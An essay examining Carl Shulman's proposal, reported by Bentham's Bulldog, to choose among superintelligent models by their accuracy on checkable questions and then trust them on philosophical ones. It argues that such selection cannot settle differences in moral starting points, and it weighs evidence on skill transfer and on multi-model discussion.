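Bentham's Bulldog reports a proposal by Carl Shulman in which developers would train several superintelligent models, each with a different approach to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions and another to simple theories. The developers would test the models on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the most accurate models and trust their answers, so nobody would need to recognise good philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is arguably the most promising plan, though the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones.

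Choosing models by their results can only select for features that affect those results. Suppose two models are equally good at forecasting, but one trusts intuitions about particular moral cases and the other prefers general principles. No forecast about the economy depends on whether it is wrong to push a man off a bridge, so we can't use forecasting results to choose between them. This can happen even within one subject. DTBench, the test on decisions, includes 130 questions without correct answers, which, according to Epoch AI, only probe attitudes. Two models could answer all the other questions correctly and still disagree on many of these.

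Other features may improve the results for reasons that don't apply to philosophy. Simple theories have been very successful in physics. A model that learned from this to prefer simplicity might favour utilitarianism, which has one basic principle, over a theory with several separate duties. But that success is evidence about physical laws, and morality may be more complicated.

The evidence that skills carry over is mixed. In the Princeton seminar, practice on philosophical texts improved scores on questions with known answers, but Shulman's plan needs skill to carry over from questions with known answers to philosophy. Philosophy majors did better than expected in verbal and logical reasoning but not in mathematics, so even in people the benefits may be limited to related skills. Extended reasoning, which companies probably train mainly on checkable questions, hardly helped 2025 models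 rate philosophical objections, though a later Claude model did rate them better when it reasoned first.

A reader of Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) makes a similar argument about people. The reader thinks humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expects to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified this way. The reader replied that acting in the world had cleared up confusions about everything from practical decisions to personal values. That may be true, but people can also become less confused by settling on a wrong answer.

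A better test of Shulman's plan might use questions that philosophers once debated and scientists later settled, such as whether matter is made of atoms. Researchers could train models only on texts from before anyone knew the answer and see which ways of reasoning led to it. This test would still favour methods that suit questions experiments can eventually settle, and whether we have free will may not be such a question.

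Shulman's plan looks more useful for rejecting bad methods than for finding the best one. A model that is often overconfident in its forecasts is probably overconfident about ethics too, so we would have good reason not to rely on it. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can reason well from the wrong starting point. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reflection may only make beliefs more consistent, in which case a model that starts with bad intuitions could keep them. But training might remove some common sources of bad intuitions, such as people's inability to picture very large numbers.

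Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of the best models, so that the quirks of any one method do less damage. If the models instead discussed their views, each could question premises the others assumed, and the discussion might show exactly where their methods diverge. Researchers could test rules for the discussion, such as "answer privately first", and keep only those that made groups more accurate on checkable questions.

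But discussion can't supply a correct starting point that none of the models has, or show which model has one. One model may treat it as obvious that a person born without legs is unfree to walk, and another that she is merely unable to. They can work out what else each view commits them to, but a better forecasting record wouldn't show which model is right about freedom.
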